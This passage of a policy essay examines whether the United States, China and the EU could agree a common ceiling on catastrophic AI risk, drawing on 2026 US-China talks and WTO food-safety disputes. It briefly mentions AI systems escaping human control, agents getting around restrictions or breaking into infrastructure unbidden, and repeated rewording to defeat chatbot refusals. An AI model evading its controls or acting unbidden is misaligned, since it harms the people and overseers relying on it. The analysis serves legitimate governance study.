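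AI also has no equivalent of a reactor's list of parts with known failure rates, and Jackson and colleagues point out that an AI system can fail in ways that hide the error. The nuclear method can probably still produce useful estimates for attacks that people carry out with AI's help, where the steps are known and the police have records of earlier attempts. It would also give states a common procedure for estimating the risk that an AI system escapes human control by a route nobody has thought of, but they would have little reason to believe the resulting number.

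## The positions of the United States, China and the European Union

Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, and the European Union has the most detailed law on frontier AI, so a worldwide ceiling on risk would have little effect without all three. None of them has proposed one. All three have publicly agreed that people should stay in control of AI, and each has some power to stop a dangerous model, but they disagree about who should decide that a model is too dangerous.

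### The United States

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". A day earlier, President Trump had told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with the help of an AI verification system. The administration will work with other states against a shared danger, but it doesn't want an international body to decide what American companies may build, which is roughly what a negotiated risk ceiling would do.

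In February 2026, the United States and Paraguay cast the only votes against appointing the members of the UN's new scientific panel. In July, the United States sent an adviser from Kratsios's office to the UN's new Geneva Dialogue, where the adviser spoke about adoption and economic growth, according to Brookings.

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which lets developers give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. Officials decide through a classified process which models count as "covered frontier models". Brookings points out that the order gives the 30 days no purpose beyond identifying those models and does not mention testing. The order puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge, while the standards agency whose center tests frontier models is only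 consulted. The order sets no tolerable level of risk. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about how the arrangement works, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

In practice, the government has been much less permissive than the order. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as de facto licensing.

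These restrictions are good evidence that the administration considers some models too dangerous to sell freely, at least for a few weeks, but they are of little use in judging how much risk it will tolerate, because it has published no standard that another government could copy or dispute. Export controls also depend on both who might obtain a model and what it can do. Several countries that joined Pax Silica, an American initiative on supply chains for chips and minerals, have since asked for reassurance that they will keep access to American models.

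The most specific American definition of catastrophe is in California law, which uses the same threshold as OpenAI's framework, 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law leaves each developer to decide what probability of such a catastrophe is acceptable. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and according to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer.

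The United States has signed different international AI texts under different presidents. Under Joe Biden, it joined the Bletchley and Seoul statements and signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, a binding treaty that it has not ratified. Under Donald Trump, it refused to sign the Paris statement but accepted the New Delhi declaration and the G20's Carolina principles. In June 2026, it and 34 other countries also signed a statement favoring a pro-growth approach to AI. None of these texts sets a limit on the probability of a catastrophe.

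### China

China's leaders have used nearly the same phrase since 2023, when their Global AI Governance Initiative called for AI to always remain under human control. Like the Manchester Compact's guardrail on control, the phrase does not specify how many failures are acceptable, and Chinese officials have not said how many would be.

China wants more international governance of AI than the United States does, and wants a large part in running it. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with a tentative headquarters in Shanghai, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it a year later. Chinese officials present it as a platform for cooperating on innovation and helping countries build their own AI industries. Experts at a discussion summarized by Brookings were skeptical, noting that no Western and few African countries had joined. One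 view was that WAICO was more about optics than clear commitments. Some skepticism about a Chinese rival is unsurprising, since many of the organizations behind the discussion are Western, but the gaps in membership are real. Because the United States has not joined, a risk limit adopted by WAICO would not bind American developers.

Chinese law contains numerical limits on AI. A company must register a chatbot before offering it to the public. Under the national standard that has applied since November 2025, the chatbot must refuse at least 95% of a set of test questions that it should not answer. Most of the questions are about banned content, such as incitement against the state, and few concern mass death.

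A refusal rate is also a poor measure of risk, because people can try again. If each rewording of a forbidden question has an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is:

1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64, or 64%

China has guidance but no law on catastrophic AI risk. The second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, published under the direction of the internet regulator in September 2025, qualitatively describes the dangers of loss of control and the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

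In July 2025 two organizations outside the government's regulators, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, published a more precise document, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It defines three zones. Developers may release a model in the green zone as normal. In the yellow zone they have to strengthen its safeguards and control who uses it, and in the red zone they should suspend development or deployment. The framework calls the boundary of the red zone a "red line", but it works more like a capability threshold than an outright prohibition, because it depends mainly on what a model can do and how people could use it.

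The laboratory then tested leading Chinese and American models and placed none in the red zone. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and the testers could not rule out yellow for biology and chemistry. These results are well over a year old, and models such as Astra can do far more. But the zones are similar enough to Western safety frameworks that experts from both sides could compare them line by line.

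The Shanghai framework is voluntary. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, made a separate set of voluntary safety commitments. They promised tests and greater transparency but did not commit to a threshold at which they would stop. Experts at the discussion that Brookings summarized disagreed about how seriously China's leaders take catastrophic risk. Some thought the leaders would act only on evidence that AI had matched people's general abilities, while others thought recent frontier models and American restrictions had already begun to change the leaders' minds.

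China signed the Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi declarations but not the Seoul statement, so it has never joined other countries in promising to look for risk thresholds. It has shown more interest in testing. In July 2026 a Chinese government research academy invited organizations around the world to pool their methods for evaluating AI models.

### The European Union

The EU has gone furthest in putting limits on AI into law, but even there the developer chooses how much risk is acceptable. Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, which places duties on the developer but does not ban the model. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and may argue that the model still poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computing power as posing systemic risk.

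Companies can meet those duties by following the code of practice. Every signatory must assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For each, the company defines measurable tiers, normally based on the model's capabilities, and explains which tier would be unacceptable. It must leave a safety margin, and it may not continue to develop, sell or use a model whose risk it finds unacceptable.

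One signatory could decide that a model is unacceptable once it helps a novice make a known pathogen, while another could wait until it helps an expert make a new one. Both would comply if they adequately justified their choices. But the Commission's AI Office judges whether a justification is adequate. If it kept rejecting justifications for the looser limit, Europe could arrive at a common tolerable level of risk case by case, without negotiating one.

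Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules by fining a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and by ordering it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Most large American developers signed the code, although Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

The European Union also faces competitive pressure. This year it delayed the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, by 16 months. The delay left the duties for frontier models in place, but it suggests that the EU is unlikely to adopt a strict ceiling on risk alone.

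At the Geneva Dialogue, Roberto Viola, a senior Commission official, asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom, according to Brookings. The EU signed the Seoul and Paris statements and the Council of Europe's convention. In September, the Commission joined 21 countries in calling for mandatory testing. It also joined Pax Silica, so it is working with the United States on supply chains while asking for stricter rules than the United States wants.

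The three systems lead to different decisions about the same model:

| | What brings a model under scrutiny | Who decides how much catastrophic risk is too much | How the government can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | A classified designation | Officials, by no published standard | Export controls, or an informal request |
| China | Release to the public | Mostly the developer | Refusing or withdrawing registration |
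| European Union | More than 10^25 training operations, or designation | The developer, subject to review by the Commission | An order to restrict, withdraw or recall the model |

### The US-China talks: Beijing and Washington

The United States and China, the two governments that matter most for a ceiling on AI risk, began to discuss that risk at the highest level in 2026. Before Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued for official talks, saying that Chinese models would probably soon match American ones at hacking and that criminals could misuse either anywhere in the world.

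Accounts conflict on what the two leaders agreed in Beijing. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported that they had agreed to establish shared guardrails for the most powerful models. Trump told reporters that they had discussed "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time", but Gizmodo's *Trump Says He Discussed ‘Standard’ AI Safety Guardrails With Xi* pointed out that no standard guardrails exist. TNW noted that no signed text appeared. Mitchell (2026), in *Hegseth*, reported that at the end of May the US secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, who had been in Beijing, described only an agreement to keep discussing whether to set guardrails together. Hegseth's version is more believable, since the later meetings also began from the question of whether to have guardrails at all.

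According to The Wire China, American media listed the topics as unexpected behavior by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and the misuse of open-source tools by non-state groups. If these reports are right, the topics were well chosen, because the first and last are central to most proposals for a ceiling on risk.

Xi visited Washington in September. Trump wrote that he wanted AI left exactly where it was, adding, "That is China's position also", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi said the same day that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) interpreted this as some openness to setting boundaries. That is a fair reading, though Xi did not propose a boundary.

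During the visit, the United States and China agreed to set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, observed that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose. The two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

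The United States and China used different names for the subject of their talks. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for all AI, and said that China had agreed to the term. The Chinese government's text, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents alongside the American one, calls it an "AI Dialogue". The difference hardly matters in a conversation but would matter in a treaty, because a limit on "superintelligence" would apply to every chatbot in Trump's sense of the word, but only to far more capable systems in researchers' sense.

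### The US-China talks: Shenzhen

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the preparations, raised expectations for the next meeting. On November 10 he said the dialogue should let the two sides share their best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips.

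Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) reports that Trump told the leaders AI had "some bad elements" that people had to manage carefully, but that the United States would "oppose any form of robust regulation". He then told NBC that he and Xi had agreed it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails". They had not discussed what the minimum was, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

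Trump could oppose robust regulation and favor a minimum without contradicting himself. But the minimum is undefined, and could be anything from a telephone line between two ministries to a ban on certain models. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not define it either. It reports that Xi asked for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and repeated that AI must stay under human control, but it does not mention guardrails.

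Bessent made the most specific claim after he returned, telling CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he described the agreement at one point as covering "any military decisions" and at another as ruling out autonomy only for "major military actions". Under the narrower version, an army could let AI choose the targets of individual drone strikes.

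Xinhua's report doesn't mention this agreement either. When Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, both governments published the commitment, so China's silence this time is a reason for caution. The agreement would be more convincing if each country wrote it into its military rules. The United States has had a recent opportunity to do so, because in June Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. The existing directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not always mean that a person approves each attack.

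Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. George Chen, a partner at the consultancy The Asia Group, thinks the two countries can make progress on farm trade more easily than on AI or chip controls (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

### Where a common ceiling would fail

Suppose that the three powers agreed that AI should create no more than a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe worldwide each year. They would then have to divide this allowance among themselves and everyone else. Shares based on computing power, of which the United States has about 75%, China 15% and everyone else 10%, look quite different from shares based on population:

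| Way of dividing a yearly risk of 0.1% | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| By computing power | 0.075% | 0.015% | 0.01% at most |
| By population | 0.004% | 0.018% | 0.006% |
| Equally among the three | 0.033% | 0.033% | 0.033% |

Dividing the total allowed risk by population would give the United States about one-eighteenth of what it would get if the total were divided by computing power. The United States would surely reject a division by population, and China has no reason to accept a division by computing power, which would give the United States five times as much as China. Leaving the total undivided would avoid this dispute, but each country would then have a reason to use up the allowance before the others did.

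Models that anyone can download would cause another dispute. Suppose that a model without safeguards would create a 0.2% yearly chance of a catastrophe, and that safeguards stop 99% of misuse. If the developer keeps the model on its own computers, the remaining risk is:

0.002 × 0.01 = 0.00002, or 0.002%

Suppose the ceiling limits total risk worldwide to 0.1%, and a model with its safeguards in place creates a risk of 0.002%, a fiftieth of that limit. If the developer publishes the weights, users can remove the safeguards, and the same model creates a risk of 0.2%, twice the limit. The ceiling would apply equally to every country, but it would restrict China most because Chinese companies publish the strongest open models. Experts at the Brookings discussion thought these releases had done more than China's diplomatic promises to help other countries build AI. They also saw Chinese companies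 becoming less open for commercial reasons, which could make a dispute over the ceiling easier to settle.

A limit would also hurt whoever is ahead. If American developers reach a forbidden capability in January and Chinese developers reach it eight months later, a ban would take away the Americans' entire lead but would not constrain the Chinese until September. This may be part of why Xi finds it easier than Trump to talk about boundaries. A limit on risk would restrict the leading country less than a limit on capability, because a company with better safeguards could build more capable systems before reaching it. But the United States would then have to trust China's estimate of its own safeguards, and even allied governments have no agreed way to check such an estimate.

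Bessent argues that the American lead is the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. China objects to the chip controls that help preserve that lead, and would probably want the United States to relax them in return for accepting a limit. Each side would therefore want terms that the other considers dangerous or disadvantageous. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they place on AI for competition makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

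Rival states can agree on a shared number, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they limited the size of nuclear tests in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974. But each country could use seismographs abroad to estimate the size of the other's explosions, and even so, the United States did not ratify the treaty until 1990, after the two sides had agreed on better ways to verify it.

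The European Union is the most likely of the three to accept a ceiling on risk, and the Commission could apply one through the existing AI Act. But the EU has few frontier developers, and the Act does not cover military systems. The EU also could not commit its members' armed forces to the one restriction that the United States says it has agreed with China.

### What the three could agree on

The three powers largely agree on which disasters to prevent. The European code, the Chinese governance framework and the agenda that American media reported for Beijing all cover AI systems that escape control and, in some form, misuse by people outside governments. All three powers also have testing before release, although it is voluntary in the United States, compulsory in Europe and mainly about banned content in China. An agreement on what to test for would require less of the United States than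 a ceiling on risk, since American officials could still decide what to do with the results.

Experts at the Brookings discussion doubted that the UN would achieve much unless the United States and China first cooperated on narrower problems. They suggested joint responses to incidents with open models, or reporting of AI risks to the financial system.

The new incident channel is the most practical place to start, because all three powers already have reporting rules that could serve as models. Signatories of the European code have two days to report that a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. California allows 15 days for most critical safety incidents but 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death. Chinese operators of critical infrastructure must report a serious cyber incident within an hour, whether or not AI caused it.

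For the channel to work, Washington and Beijing need to decide how serious an incident must be before one alerts the other. Important warnings will be lost among thousands of trivial ones if they report every agent that gets around a restriction, but the first message will arrive too late if they report only mass deaths. If each had to report any AI system that breaks into critical infrastructure without being instructed to, they would share a definition of a serious event. This rule would not set a tolerable level of risk, but after a few years both governments would have the same record of how often such events happen, which they could use to test each other's estimates.

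## The food-safety treaty and the sovereignty objection

A common ceiling on AI risk would stop governments from deciding for themselves how much risk to accept, which they could still do if they only shared incident reports. Some governments would object to any ceiling for that reason. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which oversees the trade rules that most countries follow, faced the same objection over food. A treaty in force since 1995 lets each member choose its own tolerable level of risk, provided it can defend its rules with scientific evidence. That arrangement relies on border controls, which cannot keep out an AI catastrophe.

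### The case for leaving the level to each state

Countries have different reasons to take risks. If AI might cure diseases that kill many people young, a country where those diseases are common has more to gain from rapid progress than a country where most people live to 85. The economist Charles Jones estimates that longer lives justify far more risk than extra wealth does. A single ceiling would override the first country's choice to accept more risk, and no scientific finding could show that the choice was wrong.

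Voters can also remove an elected government that allows too much danger or forbids too much progress, but they can't remove an international council. A treaty may bind governments that take office decades after it is signed.

A global risk level could also entrench the lead of the countries now ahead. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) says that because chips and AI capabilities are concentrated in the United States and China, other countries depend on technology they don't control and are less able to shape the standards for it. A limit on new training would preserve that gap. MIRI's draft treaty would let people keep using existing models, and most of the best ones are American or Chinese. It would also give a veto only to those two countries. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 similarly recognizes five nuclear powers and requires all its other members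 to forgo the weapons. India refused to sign it, objecting that it was discriminatory.

The last worry is that inspections could compromise security. To check that a developer is complying with a risk ceiling, inspectors might need to see its training methods, safeguards and records of chip use, information that would help a rival copy a model or attack it. Governments have reason to fear this, since American officials acknowledged in 1999 that US spies had worked under cover on the United Nations teams looking for Iraq's weapons. The risk is greater where military and civilian projects share data centers. Such worries help explain why the White House rejects "centralized control" of AI by international bodies.

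### What the food-safety treaty leaves to each country

The WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*, or SPS Agreement, covers rules that protect people, animals and plants from contaminated food, pests and disease. According to the WTO (2021), it aims to let countries ensure that their food is safe by their own standards, while keeping them from using health rules as an excuse to protect their farmers from foreign competition.

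The central term is the "appropriate level of protection", meaning the level a member considers appropriate to protect life or health within its territory. According to a note in the treaty, many members call this the "acceptable level of risk". In effect, each country sets its own tolerable level of risk.

In return, countries must base their rules on a risk assessment. They may not set arbitrarily different levels in comparable situations if the differences discriminate against other countries or disguise a trade barrier. Their rules may not restrict trade more than the chosen level requires. If an exporting country demonstrates that its different safety methods achieve the importer's level, the importer must accept them. When the evidence is insufficient, a country may adopt a provisional rule, but it must seek better evidence and review the rule within a reasonable time.

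The treaty also refers to shared standards for additives, contaminants and drug residues written by the Codex Alimentarius Commission, a joint body of the World Health Organization and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. If a country's rule conforms to a Codex standard, other members must presume the rule is lawful unless they can show otherwise. A country may set a more protective rule if it can justify it scientifically. When a new rule departs from the standard and could significantly affect trade, the country must notify the other members early and give them time to comment.

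Most of these duties restrain strict countries. Exporters have no reason to complain about a country whose rules on imported meat are too lax, and the treaty sets no minimum level of safety. An AI agreement would need the opposite emphasis, since the main worry is governments that allow too much risk.

### The Hormones dispute

In the 1980s, what is now the European Union banned the use of growth hormones in cattle and the import of meat from treated animals. The United States and Canada challenged the import ban, which covered six hormones. Codex had standards for five of them. In January 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body, then its highest court for trade disputes, ruled on the case.

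A lower panel had decided that a rule "based on" a Codex standard must provide the same level of protection as the standard. The Appellate Body disagreed, because that reading would have turned Codex recommendations into binding law. It held that a country's right to choose a higher level of protection is a right of its own and not an exception to a general duty to follow Codex. But a risk assessment must reasonably support whatever rule the country adopts.

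The judges gave governments considerable freedom in assessing risk. The risk need not reach a minimum size, and a government may rely on a minority of qualified and respected scientists. But it cannot rely solely on the theoretical doubt that remains because science can never prove a substance completely harmless.

The European ban failed even under these generous rules. Some of the studies that Europe cited had found the hormones safe if farmers used them properly, and others concerned hormones in general rather than residues in meat. One expert, Dr. Lucier, estimated that of every million women, about 110,000 would get breast cancer, one of them from eating treated meat. The judges noted that if this was realistic, the number of cases among the EU's 371 million people could be as high as:

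371,000,000 × 0.000001 = 371

Lucier's figure of one in a million is a tenth of the cancer risk that the World Health Organization normally accepts in drinking water. The judges rejected the figure because he had not derived it from studies of hormone residues in meat, not because it was small. It therefore could not outweigh the studies that had examined those residues.

The Appellate Body was more sympathetic to the EU on consistency. The panel had criticized the EU for banning hormones while allowing two other growth-promoting drugs, carbadox and olaquindox. The Appellate Body found no disguised trade barrier, because the EU had also banned its own farmers from using the hormones and the public's fear of them was genuine.

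Europe lost the case but kept its ban. According to The Cattle Site's *WTO Dispute on Hormone-treated Meat*, the United States and Canada won permission in 1999 to charge 100% duties on European exports worth US$116.8 million and C$11.3 million. The American amount equaled about 31 cents a year for each EU resident. In 2003 the EU adopted a new directive supported by a new risk assessment. In *Measures concerning meat and meat products (hormones)*, the US trade representative's office acknowledges that the ruling left countries broad discretion over the level of protection, and lists the dispute as still pending.

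The treaty could therefore penalize Europe for its choice but not force it to change course. This is tolerable when a country is too careful, since the cost falls mostly on its own consumers and on foreign farmers. It would be a poor outcome for AI if a government could accept a modest penalty and let its developers exceed a limit on extinction risk.

### The Salmon dispute and zero risk

Australia had prohibited imports of fresh, chilled and frozen salmon since 1975, and it defended the ban by listing 24 diseases that might spread to its own fish. Canada challenged the ban, and in 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled on a point that also matters for AI: a country may choose "zero risk" as its level of protection. The Appellate Body called this choice the country's "prerogative" and said judges may not replace it with their own view of what is reasonable.

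The level does not have to be a number, but it can't be so vague that nobody can tell whether a less restrictive rule would achieve it. If it is that vague, judges may infer the level from the rules the country applies.

Australia lost anyway, partly because its 1996 risk assessment described what might happen without properly evaluating how likely it was. For imported diseases, the treaty requires an estimate, in words or numbers, of the probability and of how much each possible safeguard would reduce it. Australia had also been inconsistent in admitting live ornamental fish and herring for use as bait, which seemed at least as likely as the salmon to bring in disease. *The Weakest Link* (Atik, 2004) analyzes how this comparison put Australia in breach of the treaty. Australia had described the level of risk it accepted as "very conservative" but not zero, while a total ban on fresh salmon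 implied zero.

Australia later replaced the ban with new import rules. Canada challenged some of them, and another panel found that all but one of those had a proper basis in risk analysis. Australia could still choose a very cautious level, but it had to show how its rules followed from that level.

These standards would be hard to meet for AI risks. The British AI Security Institute's warning that AI "could advance faster" than human control describes a possibility, so a government that relied on it to defend an import ban would probably lose under the Salmon test. Evan Hubinger's personal estimate of a 10% chance of extinction might fail, as Lucier's did, because no specific study supports it. The clause on provisional measures suits AI better because it lets a government act before the evidence is complete, but it assumes that better evidence will arrive in time to correct a mistake.

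The consistency duty could also be useful. It would require a government to explain why it tolerates a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of mass death from its own developers' models but bans a foreign model with a one-in-10,000 chance. If the treaty treated reactors and AI as comparable, a government that was far stricter with reactors would have to explain that too.

### Why border controls are not enough

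In September 2026 the EU suspended imports of Brazilian meat and other animal products because of concerns about antibiotic use (ABC News, *European Union halts imports of Brazilian goods including beef*, 2026). Europeans stopped eating newly imported Brazilian beef, whatever Brazil allowed at home. Even in this case, the suspension protects Europeans only partly, because drug-resistant bacteria that evolve on Brazilian farms can still reach Europe with travelers.

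For a worldwide AI catastrophe, the border offers almost no protection. Suppose that three states set different limits on the yearly risk from their own producers, and that the producers use the full allowance. If the danger is contaminated food, each state can keep out anything that exceeds its limit. If the danger is an AI system that could kill people everywhere, the risks add up:

| | Limit the state chooses | Its people's risk from food | Its people's risk from AI |
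|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 1.01% |
| State B | 0.01% | 0.01% | 1.01% |
| State C | 1% | 1% | 1.01% |

State A's people face about 10,000 times the AI risk their government chose. Even if State A used its freedom under the Salmon ruling to choose zero risk and banned AI completely at home, its people would still face a risk of about 1.01%, because State C's tolerance determines almost everyone's exposure.

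The food-safety approach works for some harms from AI. A country that considers a foreign chatbot unsafe for children, or a foreign diagnostic system unreliable, can block the service and protect most of its people. Blocking a model is harder once anyone can download its weights, and a domestic block would not protect the country from a pandemic that someone used the model to start elsewhere.

This weakens the sovereignty objection considerably. If each people has the right to choose the risk it lives with, State C violates that right for everyone in State A, whose voters cannot remove State C's government. The SPS Agreement lets a country choose a level of protection within its own territory, but that principle gives it no authority to choose for another country.

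### The reply that states already have this freedom

Defenders of national discretion can point out that states already impose many risks on their neighbors. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, radioactive fallout led to restrictions on sheep farms as far away as Wales. Yet no treaty sets a maximum probability for a reactor accident, and the American limit on core damage is ten times looser than the French one. Countries license their own high-security laboratories for dangerous pathogens, although a leak could start a pandemic. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each country chooses its own emissions target.

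This accurately describes how states behave, and it suggests that a ceiling on AI risk would be unusual. It is weaker as an argument that states should treat AI the same way. Governments may have been too relaxed about laboratories. They were also able to tighten reactor rules after Chernobyl because nearly everyone had survived it, which might not be true of an AI disaster.

The discretion also has legal limits. International law already requires states to take reasonable care that activities on their territory do not cause serious harm in other countries. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states have a stronger duty: they must regulate the risk of extinction from AI and cooperate in reducing it, even though nobody knows the probability. They base this on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty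 is no excuse for delaying action against irreversible harm. They would also require developers to understand their products' dangers before selling them, because developers hold most of the information.

It is disputed whether the precautionary principle goes that far. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge a weaker interpretation, under which states may take precautions but do not have to. The Hormones ruling fits this interpretation better. It let governments act on minority scientific opinion but held that precaution does not excuse them from assessing the risk as the treaty requires.

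Even the stronger duty would not set a common limit on risk. A state that must take appropriate measures against extinction still has to decide whether a probability of one in 10,000 or one in 100 million is low enough. The legal argument is therefore a good answer to a government that claims it may do nothing, but it is less effective against one that already regulates AI and wants to choose its own tolerable level of risk.

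### Designs that leave room for national choice

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that several proposals for governing AI internationally would combine features of existing bodies such as ICAO and the IAEA. It also notes that states agree less about the dangers of AI than they did about those of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Four designs would make a common limit easier for states to accept, though each has a different drawback.

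States could agree on a minimum standard and remain free to exceed it. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022) proposes a convention of this kind, which would prevent some of the worst behavior by AI systems and leave less fundamental protections to other agreements. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) discusses an existing example, the WTO's treaty on intellectual property (TRIPS), which requires members to protect patents for at least 20 years and lets them go further. A minimum standard protects strict states from lax ones, but it takes away the freedom to accept more risk, which objectors want to keep. Consensus bargaining would also tend to lower the standard. And a minimum can favor the countries already ahead, as poorer countries complained when TRIPS patents kept medicines expensive.

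Another option is to let states file exceptions, as they do in aviation. The SPS Agreement allows developing countries to request exceptions too, but only for specified duties and a limited time. Exceptions make it easier for reluctant states to join, but they would ruin a ceiling on catastrophic risk. Suppose that 19 states each hold their developers to a yearly risk of one in a million, and a twentieth files an exception for one in 1,000:

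19 × 0.000001 + 0.001 = 0.001019

The one exception accounts for 98% of the total. Exceptions would do much less damage if they covered only matters such as reporting deadlines, or if only countries without frontier developers could use them.

A third design sets a common level but leaves enforcement to national regulators, as the EU does with its radiation limit. This answers much of the security objection, because foreign inspectors would not need to enter data centers. But it gives up independent proof that each state is complying. A regulator may want its own country's companies to succeed, and even two honest governments can differ 250-fold in their estimates for the same model. Outsiders could audit the regulators instead of the developers, as ICAO does in aviation. Auditors would catch a regulator with no competent staff more easily than one that chose convenient assumptions.

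In the design closest to the SPS Agreement, countries would share a method, and each government would choose its own limit but have to express it in terms that others could compare. Chatham House supports shared terms, comparable risk classifications and compatible incident reporting, without a regulator above the states. Costa Rica suggested at the UN's Geneva Dialogue that countries could reach a minimum version by 2027. If a government described its limit only as "very low", others could infer the real level from the models it allowed, as the Salmon judges said they could for food.

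This design requires the least of national governments, but it sets no common ceiling, so State A would remain exposed to whatever risk State C chose to accept. State A could at least see how much risk it was bearing. It could then offer State C something in return for a stricter limit, or restrict trade until State C adopted one.

States could also set their own risk levels for harms that stay within their borders and adopt a common ceiling only for catastrophes that would spread beyond them. National regulators would enforce the ceiling under outside audit. Negotiators would have to decide which harms the ceiling covers, and a model that can both design medicines and help someone make a pathogen would be subject to both the national levels and the common ceiling.
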